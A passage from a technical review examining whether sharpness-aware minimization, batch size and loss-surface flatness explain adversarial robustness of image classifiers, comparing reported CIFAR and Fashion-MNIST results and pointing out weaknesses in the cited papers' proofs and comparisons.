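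In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks with and without SAM and tested them against a ten-step PGD attack. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ 1/255 | ℓ∞ 2/255 | ℓ2 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.6 | 39.6 | 8.9 | 51.7 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 95.6 | 45.1 | 9.4 | 56.3 |
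| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 94.7 | 56.1 | 15.6 | 64.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 1/255 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.5 | 86.4 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 84.2 | 81.5 | 78.4 | 80.8 |

SAM improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy, but by much less than adversarial training did. Even at 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget, the best SAM network misclassified more than 84% of attacked images. Wei and colleagues suggest SAM as a lightweight substitute for adversarial training when clean accuracy must not fall. SAM needs only about twice the computation of ordinary training, compared with roughly ten times for adversarial training with ten PGD steps. But on CIFAR-10, adversarial training at 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.9 points and more than doubled robust accuracy at that budget. On CIFAR-100, it lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 points, while SAM raised it by 1.8.

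*On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, used AutoAttack, which includes attacks that do not depend on the size of the loss gradient, so gradient masking is a less likely explanation. At an ℓ2 budget of 32/255, SAM with ρ = 0.4 raised robust accuracy from 31.7% to 51.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 11.4% to 25.4% on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 128/255 reached 84.8% and 57.5%. On Tiny ImageNet, SAM raised robust accuracy from 2.5% to 10.3%, and the same adversarial training reached 32.8%.

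These gains are relative to SGD, but the paper's opening comparison on CIFAR-100 uses Adam as the baseline. Adam reached only 3.4%, so more than a third of the improvement shown there comes from the weaker baseline. The paper's SAM result for ρ = 0.3 on CIFAR-10 also needs checking, because AutoAttack accuracy is 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain in robustness by a duality between SAM and adversarial training. In a linear layer with weights *W*, an attack δ on the input *x* changes the output by *W*δ, and a weight shift *V* changes it by *Vx*. If the later layers tolerate one kind of change, they may also tolerate the other. But SAM usually computes one shift for a whole batch, and that shift would have to match a separate attack on every image, which may be why SAM gives less protection than adversarial training.

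Both papers also analyse a linear classifier with one robust feature and *n* weak ones. The robust feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with the label with probability *p*. The weak features are noisy and point towards the label by a small average amount η. The ratio of the weight on the robust feature to the total weight on the weak ones shows how much the classifier relies on the robust feature. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget ε below η multiplies this ratio by η/(η − ε). According to Wei and colleagues, SAM multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ρ² when ρ is small.

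Their SAM result overstates the effect because the proof drops a divisor of 2*n* from an exponent, where *n* is the number of weak features. With the divisor restored, SAM multiplies the ratio by about 1 + ρ²/(3*n*). With 100 weak features and ρ = 1, that is an increase of only about 0.3%, whereas adversarial training with a budget of 0.05 doubles the ratio when η is 0.1. The calculation also allows SAM to change only the weight on the robust feature. It therefore supports the direction of SAM's effect but cannot explain gains of 14 to 20 percentage points in deep networks.

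The accuracy comparisons also do not show that flatness caused those gains. On CIFAR-10, switching from Adam to SGD raised AutoAttack accuracy by 17.8 points, almost as much as adding SAM to SGD did. Measuring the sharpness of all three networks at equal clean training loss would help show whether flatness accounts for both improvements.

### Larger batches and larger eigenvalues

Changing the batch size is another way to vary sharpness without using adversarial images. Yao and colleagues trained the same small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 16 to 2,048 images. They trained each network until its training loss was at most 0.001, and each classified all its training images correctly. The table shows each network's largest Hessian eigenvalue on the training images, and its test accuracy in per cent on clean images and under FGSM with two ℓ∞ budgets.

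| Batch size | Largest eigenvalue | Clean | Budget 0.01 | Budget 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.64 | 77.7 | 42.7 | 30.4 |
| 64 | 0.77 | 77.3 | 44.8 | 32.6 |
| 128 | 1.33 | 78.8 | 39.1 | 25.2 |
| 512 | 16.88 | 79.3 | 25.1 | 12.9 |
| 2,048 | 80.18 | 77.3 | 16.3 | 3.8 |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, while the eigenvalue rose more than a hundredfold and robust accuracy collapsed. A ten-step attack gave similar results. Because all the networks fitted their training images closely, this is better evidence that sharpness and robustness are linked than most comparisons of the two. Differences in fit could still explain part of the result, since a network that ended with a loss of 0.0001 would look flatter than one that stopped at 0.001.

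The curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs did not explain the pattern. On test images, the network trained with batches of 512 had a smaller average input gradient and a smaller top input eigenvalue than the one trained with batches of 32, yet it was much less robust. Yao and colleagues suggest that large batches may make decision boundaries less stable.

*On Adversarial Robustness of Small vs Large Batch Training*, a 2019 workshop paper by Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam, repeated these experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found the same general trend, but it also reported a counterexample. The counterexample was a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale images of clothing, with a fixed learning rate of 0.01. Larger batches gave larger top eigenvalues but also higher accuracy under both FGSM and PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3.

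They then kept the ratio of learning rate to batch size constant, so a batch of 64 had a learning rate of 0.01 and a batch of 512 would have 0.08. With this ratio fixed, sharpness and robustness varied little with batch size. The trend Yao and colleagues observed therefore depends on how the learning rate changes with batch size. At a fixed learning rate, adding momentum also lowered the top eigenvalue and improved robustness in most cases.

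The counterexample shows that a larger eigenvalue does not always mean less robustness, but its networks also differed in how many weight updates they received. Kamath and colleagues trained for 100 epochs at every batch size, so a batch eight times as large meant one eighth as many updates. The large-batch networks may have fitted their training images less closely, which can raise the eigenvalue by keeping confidence low. It would be a stronger test to train every network to the same clean loss, as Yao and colleagues tried to do, and then attack them all with AutoAttack.
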